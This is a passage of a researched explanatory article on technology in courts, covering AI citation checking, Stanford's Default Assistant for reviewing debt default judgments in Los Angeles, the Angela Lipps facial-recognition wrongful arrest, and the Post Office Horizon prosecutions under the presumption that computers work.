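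A false alarm would also harm some people more than others. Many false alarms arise because free databases are incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 66% of them fabricated, compared with 25% for GPT-5. A law firm wrongly accused of citing a fabricated case can print the case from Westlaw within minutes. A self-represented litigant who found the case through a chatbot may not know whether it exists and may have no way to prove that it does. Liu and colleagues worry that people without lawyers will give up AI altogether if courts keep raising the penalties while reliable checking remains a paid service.

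The main proposal is to make the law freely available. In Canada, a non-profit database called CanLII provides court judgments from the whole country, with nearly complete coverage since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal observed that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". American courts can't assume checking is that easy, because the official federal system charges by the page and many free copies of decisions lack the page numbers that lawyers cite. Those missing page numbers are largely why every system in the test did badly on citations with wrong page numbers.

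Other proposals put the work on the person who files. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, Texas has considered a rule under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. This adds little for an opponent who cannot check the promise, and Renfer already had a duty to be truthful. Shay Elbaum's suggestion, which Lawyer Ex Machina summarises in *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), is more practical. Lawyers and self-represented litigants would have to attach a copy of any unpublished case they cite, so the filer would have to find the case first and the opponent would get the text free. As proposed, the rule would not have applied to Renfer's brief, because the decisions he misquoted were published. Requiring a copy of the page behind every quotation would have covered them, and an opponent without a subscription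 or legal training could at least have searched the page for the quoted words.

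## Debt lawsuits with no defendant, and a court tool that checks them

In most American debt lawsuits, the defendant never responds, so the claimant wins a default judgment. That leaves only the court to check the claimant's papers. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, is working with Stanford University on an AI system to help its staff do this.

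### From an unpaid card to a judgment

Many of the claimants are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid accounts from banks for a small fraction of their face value. *Junk Justice* (Holland, 2014) gives the example of a woman who stops paying a credit card on which she owes $1,000. After six months, interest and late fees bring the balance to about $1,400. The bank then charges off the debt (records it as a loss) and sells it for $56, at the average price of four cents on the dollar that federal regulators found for 2009. The buyer sues her for the $1,400 plus $210 in lawyer's fees. Banks often sold such accounts "as is", with little documentation beyond a spreadsheet.

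The buyer files a complaint and has someone deliver the summons. In many states, the defendant must then file a formal written answer by a tight deadline, sometimes for a fee of hundreds of dollars, before the court will set a hearing date, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters. If no answer arrives, the buyer requests a default judgment and, once a judge grants it, can collect from the defendant's wages or bank account. In Massachusetts, the judgment also accrues 12% interest a year, the highest rate in the country, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH News (2026).

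Few defendants respond to debt lawsuits. In the 4,400 Maryland cases that Holland studied, fewer than two in ten of the people who received a summons responded. *One-Sided Litigation* (Johnson Raba, 2023) examined 2.2 million California court records from 2009 to 2020 and found that defendants took part in fewer than one case in ten. Between 95% and 99% had no lawyer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Los Angeles system, put the response rate in that court at 6%. An earlier version, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, put it at under 9% for California as a whole.

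People sued over debts stay away from court because they are afraid, can't leave work or children, or never received the notice, according to GBH News. Some don't recognise the company that bought their debt and is now suing them. Others presumably know they owe the money and see no point in paying a fee to respond. A court that receives no answer can't tell which of these reasons applies.

### More lawsuits, and AI's uncertain part in them

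A debt buyer deciding whether to sue faces the same kind of calculation as the woman with the $400 benefits demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer has a 0.3 chance of collecting a $300 debt, so the claim is worth $90. The buyer will sue if a lawsuit costs $80 but not if it costs $120. When hardly any defendants answer the lawsuits, weak evidence barely lowers the buyer's chance of winning, so lower costs can lead buyers to file weak claims as well as strong ones.

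David Freeman Engstrom is a Stanford law professor and one of the researchers behind the Los Angeles system. He said in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology has made it easier to buy and analyse large batches of old accounts and to profit from smaller balances.

The number of debt lawsuits has grown. Massachusetts courts received 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, over 60% more than two years before, and nine companies filed more than three-quarters of them. In two southern California counties, debt collectors filed over 182,000 claims in 2025, up nearly 30% in a year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Lawsuits surged in already busy L.A. courts in 2025*. The research and policy organisation Pew reported in *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (July 2026) that one debt buyer, LVNV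 Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with data, and accounted for 23% of all their debt filings in 2025. In a dozen states and territories, cases brought by sellers and creditors rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025, according to preliminary data in *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that compiles court statistics.

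Nobody has shown how much of this growth is due to AI. The suspicion that AI contributed is based largely on the NCSC's *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?*, which found that contract cases, the category that includes most debt claims, rose through 2024 while injury and property cases stayed fairly flat. The NCSC took this as support for the idea that AI was increasing high-volume filings, but acknowledged that it had no data on whether any of the filers had used AI. Courts can't easily find out, because an adequate complaint looks the same whether a person or AI drafted it. Diane Robinson, an NCSC researcher, told The Journalist's Resource that she would be surprised if law firms were not using AI for first drafts of debt complaints.

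Robinson also argued that nothing in the economy explained the rise in contract cases, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. But Pew points to inflation and record household debt, and experts cited by GBH News add the end of pandemic relief. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. In the NCSC's data, contract filings rose by 21% in 2022, a year that was nearly over when ChatGPT was released that November, and by 15% in 2023. Debt complaints are also mostly forms with a name, a date and a sum filled in, which software could do long before chatbots. AI may well be adding to the volume now, but the evidence that cheaper data analysis and filing contributed to the rise is stronger than the evidence that generative AI did.

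### Defective claims that the court granted

Some states have tried to make up for the missing defendant by requiring more proof from the claimant. California, for example, requires a debt buyer seeking a default judgment to give the date of the last payment, support it with sworn evidence and show that it fell within the past four years. In most lawsuits, a defendant who thinks the debt is too old to sue on has to say so. The 2014 law behind California's requirements reduced default judgments for debt buyers and delayed them by ten weeks for at least a few years, according to the Debt Collection Lab, a research group at Princeton.

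These rules work only if the court applies them. Connecticut has a similar law, but researchers who examined 88 randomly chosen debt-buyer lawsuits there found that none met all the documentation requirements. The debt buyer still won a default judgment in most of them. Los Angeles does more than many courts by assigning legally trained staff to review these requests. But it receives as many as 30,000 a year, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that reviewers spend an average of four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen statutory requirements.

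To see what slips through, the Stanford team audited 188 debt-buyer cases, filed in 2023 and 2024, in which the court had granted default judgment. Law students trained by a lawyer checked each file against seven groups of legal requirements. Three students worked on each file independently, and the majority view counted. They found that

- 4% of the judgments had defects so serious that the court should have refused them, such as a debt that was too old or a missing key document;
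- 10% should have been for a lower sum, because the buyer had asked for more than its own complaint claimed;
- 32% contained errors that the buyer should have had to correct first.

The earlier version of the paper reported on 100 granted judgments, of which four should have been refused, four reduced and 37 amended. The share that should have been reduced more than doubled when the sample grew, so the small percentages are all approximate. That version also described a second sample of 100 cases, selected because the buyer had requested a default judgment, whether or not the court granted it. The court refused none of them on the grounds audited, although six had major defects.

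If 4% of 30,000 requests a year should be refused outright, the court would be wrongly granting about 1,200 judgments a year. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 600 to 2,300, and the estimate assumes that the audited cases resemble the rest. The audit tested whether the debt buyer had documented its claim, not whether the defendant owed the money. Some of those 1,200 people may therefore owe the debt, while a buyer with complete documents may be suing someone who has already paid.

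Lack of time is an obvious explanation for these errors. At four minutes each, 30,000 files take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. The law students took 14 minutes per file, which would come to about 7,000 hours. The court could therefore read every file carefully with roughly two or three more full-time reviewers, which seems possible for a court that serves nearly ten million people. But that may be too few. Daniel Bernal, another member of the team, said in Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* that checking the documents had taken over 30 minutes per case. At that speed the court would need six or seven more reviewers, and filings are still rising.

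### How the Default Assistant reads a file

The Stanford team built its AI system, the Default Assistant, to search case files and leave the decision to court staff. The system goes through each file in six steps. An average file has about 55 pages, some of them scanned images.

1. Text-recognition software turns the pages into text and keeps the layout of tables, where much of the account information sits.
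2. The system divides the text by page and converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can later find pages by topic.
3. For each part of each legal requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that best match a prepared query.
4. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables on those pages that bear on the requirement.
5. Ordinary software looks for each quotation in the original file, allowing for small differences in spacing and wording. It replaces the model's version with the exact original text and discards anything it can't find.
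6. The model receives only the passages that survived, and marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with a short explanation and citations.

In one example, the tool reports that the buyer gave 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, and quotes the sentence from page 2 of the complaint. A reviewer can click the citation to open that page with the passage highlighted. Other steps check whether the sworn evidence supports the date and whether the buyer sued in time. A requirement fails if any part of it does.

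The fifth step would have stopped the invented quotations in the Renfer brief, because the software copies quotations from the original. But the tool can still choose the wrong quotation. If the third step misses the page with the supporting evidence, the tool will probably flag a sound claim, which a reviewer can correct. The tool may also approve a bad claim, with an accurate citation, if that step misses a page that contradicts the evidence. The team reports that retrieval rarely failed on the 20 cases it used for development.

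### What the law students caught

Worledge and colleagues tested the tool on 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly chose which students would see the tool's recommendations. If time ran out, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied.

Students with the tool judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it. The exact gain was 5.3 percentage points (6.0% relative). They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, which saved about a minute and a half per case. In the earlier version, which used a slightly larger set of cases, the gain was 4.9 points (5.6% relative) and the time saving was the same.

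Pew circulated a much larger figure more widely, writing that AI-supported review can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%, and Stanford Law School's website repeated the sentence. Both figures come from the earlier version, and each is for a single requirement. The 53% is for the charge-off balance, the sum owed when the bank recorded the loss, and is 62% in the revised version. The 33% is for the date of the last payment. Still, 53% is less of an exaggeration than a comparison with 5.6% suggests, because 5.6% is based on correct answers rather than errors. Across all seven requirements, errors fell by a little over 40% in the earlier version and by about 45% in the revised one.

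It matters more which errors disappeared, because a reviewer can miss a real defect, which harms the defendant, or object to a sound claim, which harms the debt buyer. Each group made 204 reviews, and readers can use the rates published in the revised version to calculate how many errors of each kind there were.

| Requirement | Real defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | False objections without AI | False objections with AI |
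|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proved and recent enough | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's last-known address is proved | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Buyer asks for no more than the complaint claims | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance is proved | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Every later owner of the debt is proved | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| A document shows agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
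| File contains a proper sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

Students made 76 fewer errors with the tool, and 68 of the avoided errors were false objections to sound claims. They also caught eight more real defects, six of them on the requirement that compares two sums of money. Among the 11 reviews of files that the court should have refused outright, students with the tool rejected nine and students without it rejected eight. So most of the measured improvement benefited debt buyers with valid claims. Defendants may still benefit indirectly, because false objections use up staff time, and a court that sees too many may stop taking objections seriously.

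Recall, the share of real defects that reviewers catch, was lower with the tool on one requirement in the revised version and on two in the earlier one. In the earlier version, students with the tool caught 16 of 24 address defects, against 18 without it. They caught 13 of 17 defects in the charge-off balance, the requirement behind the 53% figure, against 14 without it. Differences of one or two cases are too small to prove anything, and the researchers caution against reading much into them. The answer key is also least certain for the charge-off balance. The students who prepared it agreed 92% of the time on that requirement, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement gave only 0.50, where 1 is perfect.

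The tool could help defendants more in a real courtroom, where reviewers seem to catch far fewer defects than the unaided students did. The students had more than twice as long per case as court reviewers do, and they had a checklist, which is not standard at the court. Since both groups of students had the checklist, the trial can't show how much a court would gain from adopting one alone, which would cost almost nothing.

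### Reviewers who stop checking

People also have less reason to check a tool that is usually right. The Default Assistant alone got 87% to 98% of answers right, depending on the requirement. Students using it corrected most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that students without the tool had judged correctly. The gains from accepting good recommendations outweighed these losses.

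That was in a single four-hour session, with students who knew they were in a study. A court employee who has seen the tool get hundreds of files right and has four minutes for the next one will be more tempted to approve whatever it approves. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, supports tools of this kind but warns that a court-wide system can repeat one mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026), she therefore asks for links to the record, so that courts can see what the system reviewed and why it failed to flag something.

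Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study of long-term use at the court. In August 2026, Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* described the Default Assistant as one of several tools the team was piloting, but no results from live cases have appeared. To measure over-reliance, the study will need somebody to reread a sample of the files that both the tool and the staff approved, because the defendants in those cases are unlikely to report a missed defect.

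### Facts that are not in the file

Even a perfect version of the Default Assistant would read only what the claimant filed. Suppose a debt buyer sues the wrong Maria Lopez. The file contains a real card statement, a real chain of sales and a sworn declaration, all about another woman's debt, and it meets all seven requirements. Or suppose the debt was hers, but she paid it to the company that bought it from the bank, and that company then sold the account by mistake. Unless the last buyer knows about the payment and mentions it, the papers will still show the full balance. In either case Lopez could point out the error, but the tool has no way to get information from her.

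A summons that never arrived is even harder to detect, because the defendant may not know to come to court and complain. In Maryland, the court dismissed about one in four of the cases in Holland's study because nobody had served the summons on the defendant. Those dismissals protected people whose claimants had not claimed delivery, but not a person whose summons went to an old address while the server reported delivering it. None of the seven requirements in the Stanford study covers delivery. Schwartz suggests that a court tool could also check whether and when the claimant served the papers, but it would rely on information from the claimant's side.

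The court needs information from outside the file, because better software for reading the file can't solve this problem. One simple method is to mail the defendant a letter from the court and refuse a default judgment if the post office returns it as undeliverable. The National Center for Access to Justice (NCAJ) includes this among its benchmarks for state debt laws. Pew suggests using GPS records from the person who delivers the summons. Neither method is foolproof (a new tenant may throw the letter away, for example), but both give the court information that the debt buyer did not write.

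Courts can also ask for better evidence, and several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rule against hearsay, which limits second-hand evidence. This could matter a lot when a debt buyer's employee swears to figures that a bank produced. Worledge and colleagues argue that the tool would save enough time to make stricter rules practical. The court might also use that time to approve more claims per day under the present rules. Debt buyers could run a similar check on their own papers before filing, and Schwartz recommends such a tool for claimants' lawyers. This would reduce the number of defective files, but a buyer can complete its paperwork without finding out whether the person it is suing owes the money.

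### Getting tenants to answer

The alternative is to get the defendant to respond, which the same Stanford team is testing in eviction cases. In Los Angeles in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. More than half of tenants filed no answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment. Tenants who don't answer can lose their homes without a judge hearing about a collapsed ceiling or a rent payment the landlord failed to record.

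*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) is a registered randomised trial of 20,000 cases, planned for April to September 2026. Tenants receive one of ten versions of the court's notice, depending on the last digit of their case number. Some get the existing notice and others a redesigned one, with or without links to the case documents and to an online form for filing an answer. Half also receive text-message reminders. The researchers will count how many tenants answer, find a lawyer or lose by default, and how many cases end in an eviction order. Stanford's Rhode Center, which runs the project, notes that courts have long assumed that better notices help people without lawyers but have mostly not tested this. A separate AI tool to refer tenants to legal help is in development.

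The trial has not published results yet and is registered to end in December 2027. It is large enough to detect a rise of about three percentage points in the share of tenants who answer, from around 40%. The county has some 47,000 eviction cases a year, so a rise of that size would mean tenants answering in about 1,500 more cases a year, though most of them would still face the landlord's lawyer without one of their own.

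## A facial recognition arrest that bank records disproved

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent 163 days in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Bank records from before her arrest placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She was held that long despite protections that ought to make mistaken identity easy to correct. People can ignore a debt lawsuit, but police bring a criminal defendant to court, and the state must provide a lawyer if she faces jail and can't afford one.

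### From a fake identity card to a warrant

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, according to the local broadcaster WDAY. Police in neighboring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud. A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) reports that they ran the photograph on a fake card through Clearview AI, a face search program with billions of pictures, many copied from the internet. The program returned a social media photograph of Lipps. West Fargo's detectives did not think they had enough evidence to charge anyone, but their department shared the result with Fargo police, who had requested it, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

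A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence photo, and concluded she was the woman in the video. Fargo police sent the case to the State's Attorney, the county prosecutor, on 2 June. On 1 July the prosecutor charged Lipps, and a judge issued a warrant and authorised her extradition. Her lawyers later said they had seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota, although the officers knew she lived in Tennessee.

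US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting four children. Most of the later dates come from a Fargo police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Tennessee tells Cass County, which includes Fargo, that Lipps has waived extradition | 98 |
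| 30 October | She enters the Cass County jail, and the prosecutor's office learns of it | 108 |
| 5 December | The prosecutor tells a Fargo detective that she is in custody | 144 |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells the prosecutor about evidence that may clear her | 151 |
| 19 December | Police interview her for the first time | 158 |
| 24 December | The jail releases her, a day after the dismissal of the charges | 163 |

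### Where the time went

Accounts differ on why Lipps was held in Tennessee for 108 days. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that Fargo's assistant chief, Travis Stefonowicz, said she was arrested for a probation violation and that it was unclear whether she had been serving time for it or waiting for extradition. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that her lawsuit also mentions alleged probation violations, linked to earlier, unrelated conduct, which Tennessee had to resolve before sending her to North Dakota. FindLaw, a legal information site, attributes the delay to her attempt to contest extradition. WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026) reports that she had no bail and no chance to plead her case until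 she reached North Dakota. WDAY reported that she had an appointed lawyer in Tennessee, but only for the extradition.

Lipps, who could not pay a $100,000 bond, was in Fargo for another 36 days before the police who had started the case learned she was there. Police Chief Dave Zibolski blamed a communication gap with the county and said that his department could have resolved the matter sooner if someone had told it, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). According to the police timeline, the prosecutor's office had known since 30 October. The county sheriff said that his deputies only fetch the person named in a warrant and that the police and the prosecutor handle the case, as KVRR's *Cass County Sheriff Discusses Public Backlash to Angela Lipps Situation* reports.

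Her lawyer in North Dakota, Jay Greenwood, asked her for her bank records. They showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee during the fraud in Fargo, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. The case ended eleven days after the prosecutor heard about this evidence.

Nobody handling the case before Greenwood treated it as their job to look for these records. The detective could have looked before he asked for a warrant, but afterwards he was waiting for news of an arrest. A prosecutor must hand over favourable evidence that the state holds, but a bank held these records. The sheriff's deputies had a valid warrant. Lipps could have asked for her own statements, but she says she had no idea why the marshals had taken her, and a person who doesn't know the dates of a crime can't tell which bank records would clear her.

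### How a face search finds a lookalike

A face search program turns each face into numbers that describe its features. It compares the numbers for the search picture, called the probe image, with those for every picture in its gallery, and lists the closest faces in order of similarity. The ranking can't show whether the person in the probe image is in the gallery. If she isn't, the first name on the list may belong to the innocent person who looks most like her.

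Many systems report only faces above a set similarity score. For those,

expected lookalikes = number of other people in the gallery × chance that one of them scores high enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gallery holds ten million people and that one stranger in a million scores high enough to be returned as a candidate. The search will return about ten lookalikes. If the culprit is in the gallery too, one of about eleven candidates is the right one. Otherwise none is. A bigger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more lookalikes, with stronger resemblances, who may live anywhere in the country. Lipps had an unusually good alibi because she lived far from Fargo, but the distance also meant that she spent months in jail before she could present it to anyone there.

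Fargo's detectives also assumed that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance pictures for the search, but it had searched only the photograph on the fake card. Zibolski conceded in March 2026 that a person who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. It is unclear from published accounts whether the card showed a stranger who resembled Lipps or a photograph of Lipps taken from the internet, in which case the software made no mistake.

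### Why comparing the photographs adds little

The face search selected Lipps because she looked like the woman in the video, so the detective should have expected a resemblance whether or not she was guilty. If an anonymous caller had named her and the detective had then noticed the resemblance, it would have been strong evidence, because few people a caller might name would happen to look like the culprit.

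Suppose one of the eleven candidates above is guilty, and a detective would see a match with the culprit 95% of the time and with an innocent lookalike 80% of the time. A match then raises the chance that a given candidate is guilty from 9% to just under 11%. If the detective would see a match with only one innocent candidate in a thousand, as might be true of people named for reasons other than their looks, a match would raise that chance to 99%.

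Police often put the face that facial recognition software found into a photo lineup with people who look less like the suspect, and the witness picks that face. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

The Fargo detective's comparison should have been a slightly better test than most because he used video that the software had never searched. But a fraudster has good reason to carry a card with a photo that looks like her. Fargo's detectives also believed the software had already matched the video. Lipps's lawsuit alleges visible differences in build, facial features and tattoos.

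### Leads and corroboration

Police and software companies generally agree that a match is only an investigative lead. Clearview told A&E that its product "does not make identifications, draw conclusions or recommend arrests". According to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*, West Fargo police chief Pete Nielsen called facial recognition "just a tool" and said an agency that receives a lead must investigate it and decide whether to bring charges. This is sensible, and West Fargo's detectives followed it when they charged nobody.

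Review fails when each agency leaves the checking to the next. In a mid-March interview, Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), the Fargo police chief defended the "checks and balances" in the process, by which he mainly meant that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case. But their review could be no better than the file the police had sent them, just as the Los Angeles court staff depended on a debt buyer's papers.

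A week later Zibolski admitted his department had made mistakes. He apologised to the public but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He also barred his detectives from using West Fargo's software, ordered training, and said police and the sheriff were working on a formal notice for when someone wanted by Fargo enters the jail. The next day the department adopted its first written policy on the technology, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). Under the policy, officers may not arrest anyone or establish probable cause on a face match alone. They should submit every available picture of the suspect, and a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the match before the case goes to a prosecutor.

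Under the policy, officers are also supposed to record how they confirmed the person's identity. The policy's examples include bank records, which would have cleared Lipps, and a "review of open social media accounts", which is part of what the Fargo detective did. An officer learns very little from seeing the same face again in a candidate's pictures, but the account could be the best evidence in the file if it shows where she was on the day of the crime. A better rule would require at least one fact that an innocent lookalike would probably not share, such as a fingerprint or a phone's location.

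Detroit police accepted a stricter rule when they settled a lawsuit over another wrongful arrest. Officers there may no longer request a warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup, and Indiana has put a similar protection into law, according to Yu and Wessler. Judges can enforce such rules only if the warrant application mentions the face recognition search and the evidence against the match. In the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man arrested in 2024, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer left out a search of licence plate records indicating that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident.

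Lipps sued Fargo and Lucas Heck, the detective who requested the warrant, for $10 million in September 2026. She says she lost her home, her car and other property while in jail. According to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026), the city denies her allegations and has asked the federal court to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would stop her from bringing it again. The criminal charges were dismissed without prejudice, so prosecutors could still refile them. Police have arrested another person over the frauds, which Zibolski described as the work of an organised group.

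### Disclosure of the search

A defendant who knows about the search can ask which picture the police used and who else the software suggested. The leading American ruling on such requests came from Francisco Arteaga's case in New Jersey. After an armed robbery in 2019, state analysts found no match for the robber, so local detectives sent the footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there identified Arteaga's old mugshot as a "possible match". Two store employees then picked him from a photo array, although one had not been there during the robbery.

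Arteaga's lawyer asked for thirteen items, including the software's error rates and source code, the analyst's qualifications and any changes made to the pictures. The trial judge refused. *State v. Arteaga*, an appeals court opinion by Mawla (2023), reversed that decision and ordered disclosure. Prosecutors then said they could not supply the details, largely because the search had happened in another state. After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, Arteaga pleaded guilty to get home to his children, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024).

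New Jersey's highest court has since narrowed the ruling. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that judges should not apply the thirteen items as a checklist in every case. The state must identify the tools and materials it used and show how it used them, which in most cases will be the minimum for a fair trial. The defence can obtain source code and other trade secrets only after showing a particular need for them.

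Miles faces a murder charge. Police had run facial recognition searches on an Instagram photograph of a man an informant knew as "Fat Daddy". One search returned ten possible matches, with Miles ranked eighth. In another, the top five results were all pictures of him. Prosecutors argued that the match was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial. The court answered that the search records might help Miles challenge the witnesses who identified him, or suggest that someone else was guilty. If courts accepted the prosecution's argument, police could use a face match to find a suspect without the match ever being subject to the rules on computer evidence, such as the English presumption that computers work properly.

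Most defendants probably lose little under the narrower ruling, because a lawyer can read a list of ten candidates in a minute and ask why police ignored the first seven, but would need an expert to make use of source code. The basic records would also have mattered in Fargo, where the chief did not learn which picture West Fargo had searched until March 2026, almost three months after Lipps's release. But a right to disclosure helps only if the records exist and prosecutors hand them over. The state gave Miles four pages of results, and the state police found no record of any request in his case. In 2024 a New Jersey public defender said that prosecutors were still failing to provide the material *Arteaga* required.

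### Arrests that no list includes

Yu and Wessler list fourteen people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after a false face match. One of them, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail from June 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, and her case appeared on the list only about five years later. The list omits Kylese Perryman, for whom the ACLU of Minnesota sued over a similar arrest. Like the database of invented citations, it counts errors that somebody discovered, so it is a poor guide to how often face searches go wrong. Wessler believes the true number of wrongful arrests is far higher, because police often don't tell defence lawyers or judges that they used the software.

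A guilty plea makes an error even less likely to be discovered. People usually reach the list because prosecutors dropped the charges and evidence such as an alibi became public. A plea leads to a conviction, often without further investigation, and there is no trial at which a lawyer might ask how police first got the name. An innocent person who can't pay bail may have good reason to plead guilty if it means going home this week instead of waiting months for a trial. Arteaga, who is not on the list, at first denied the robbery and told police he had been visiting relatives that day, but he later pleaded guilty. Without a trial, outsiders can't tell whether he belongs on it.

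### A lawyer before the transfer

Corroboration would have helped Lipps most, since it could have prevented her arrest. Once she was in jail, the surest remedy was a lawyer who could contest the charges themselves. Greenwood and the Fargo authorities took 53 days to get from her first court appearance in North Dakota to the dismissal. If a lawyer had started the same work the day after her arrest and taken just as long, the charges would have been dismissed in early September, while she was still in Tennessee. The probation matter might have kept her in jail longer, but she would have avoided the transfer to Fargo and the eight weeks there.

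This would not require Tennessee's courts to decide a North Dakota case. The appointed extradition lawyer could also be assigned to request the charging papers, collect any alibi and send it to the prosecutor in the other state. North Dakota could instead appoint its own lawyer as soon as another state arrests someone on its warrant, and that lawyer could first meet the client by video. Either option would use some public money, but a few hours of a lawyer's time is a small expense compared with 163 days in jail. The lawyer would also need to know that a face search had produced the suspect's name, because that is a strong reason to ask for an alibi at the first meeting.

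## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting system the Post Office installed in its British branches from around 2000, was ordinary software, not AI. It is a useful comparison because people first challenged it without the means to examine it, and later had those means. For about fifteen years the Post Office used Horizon's figures to sue and prosecute sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, and very few could show that the figures were wrong. Angela Lipps's lawyer cleared her with records from her own bank, but the sub-postmasters needed records held by the Post Office and its supplier, the technology company Fujitsu. Then 555 claimants sued together and won, with their own computer expert and an outside investor's money.

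### How Horizon produced missing money

At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock in the branch and compared the result with Horizon's figure:

shortfall = cash and stock in Horizon's accounts − cash and stock counted in the branch

Theft reduces the cash in a branch, while a software fault can increase the amount Horizon records as being there. The shortfall looks the same either way. The Dalmellington bug, for example, could make a branch record the same cash delivery more than once. In 2015 Horizon counted a single £8,000 delivery four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 that did not exist. Computer Weekly made the bug public that year. A branch manager would probably notice an extra £24,000 on the day of a delivery, but a smaller error that came to light weeks later would be much harder to trace.

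The Post Office treated sub-postmasters as liable for shortfalls, and Horizon had no way for them to record a dispute. To close the accounts and keep trading, they had to pay the money in, accept it as a debt or enter a false figure for the cash. Many who entered a false figure later faced charges of false accounting.

Fujitsu's engineers recorded faults and workarounds in a database called the Known Error Log. Sub-postmasters could not read it, and helpline staff told some of them that nobody else was having problems. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

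### A presumption in place of proof

In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party using computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was working properly at the time and that any faults had not affected the output, as Baroness Chakrabarti explained in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Post Office complained during a government consultation that this was "somewhat onerous" for its prosecutions, Computer Weekly reports. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, recommended repeal, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either obvious or result from bad data entry. The repeal took effect in 2000.

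Courts at the time presumed under common law that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden of proof returns to the party relying on it, as explained in *Call for evidence*, a notice from EWI, a body for expert witnesses. This was difficult in the Horizon cases because the best evidence of a malfunction was in Fujitsu's log, and a defendant who couldn't already point to a malfunction had trouble persuading anyone that she needed the log. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the difficulty of rebutting the presumption "bordering on oppressive", especially in private prosecutions. In most of the Horizon cases, the Post Office was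 investigator, prosecutor and alleged victim.

The presumption also makes it easier to commit a common statistical mistake, which is to treat a system's overall reliability as the chance that a particular shortfall is real. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that in one year Horizon wrongly shows a large shortfall at 50 of 10,000 branches and correctly shows one at 50 others where the sub-postmaster stole. The system is free of serious error at 99.5% of branches, so a witness could honestly call it reliable. But investigators visit only branches with a shortfall, and half of the sub-postmasters with a large one are innocent. The jury needs to know what share of shortfalls are false, and the system's general record cannot show that.

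### Three opponents before the group action

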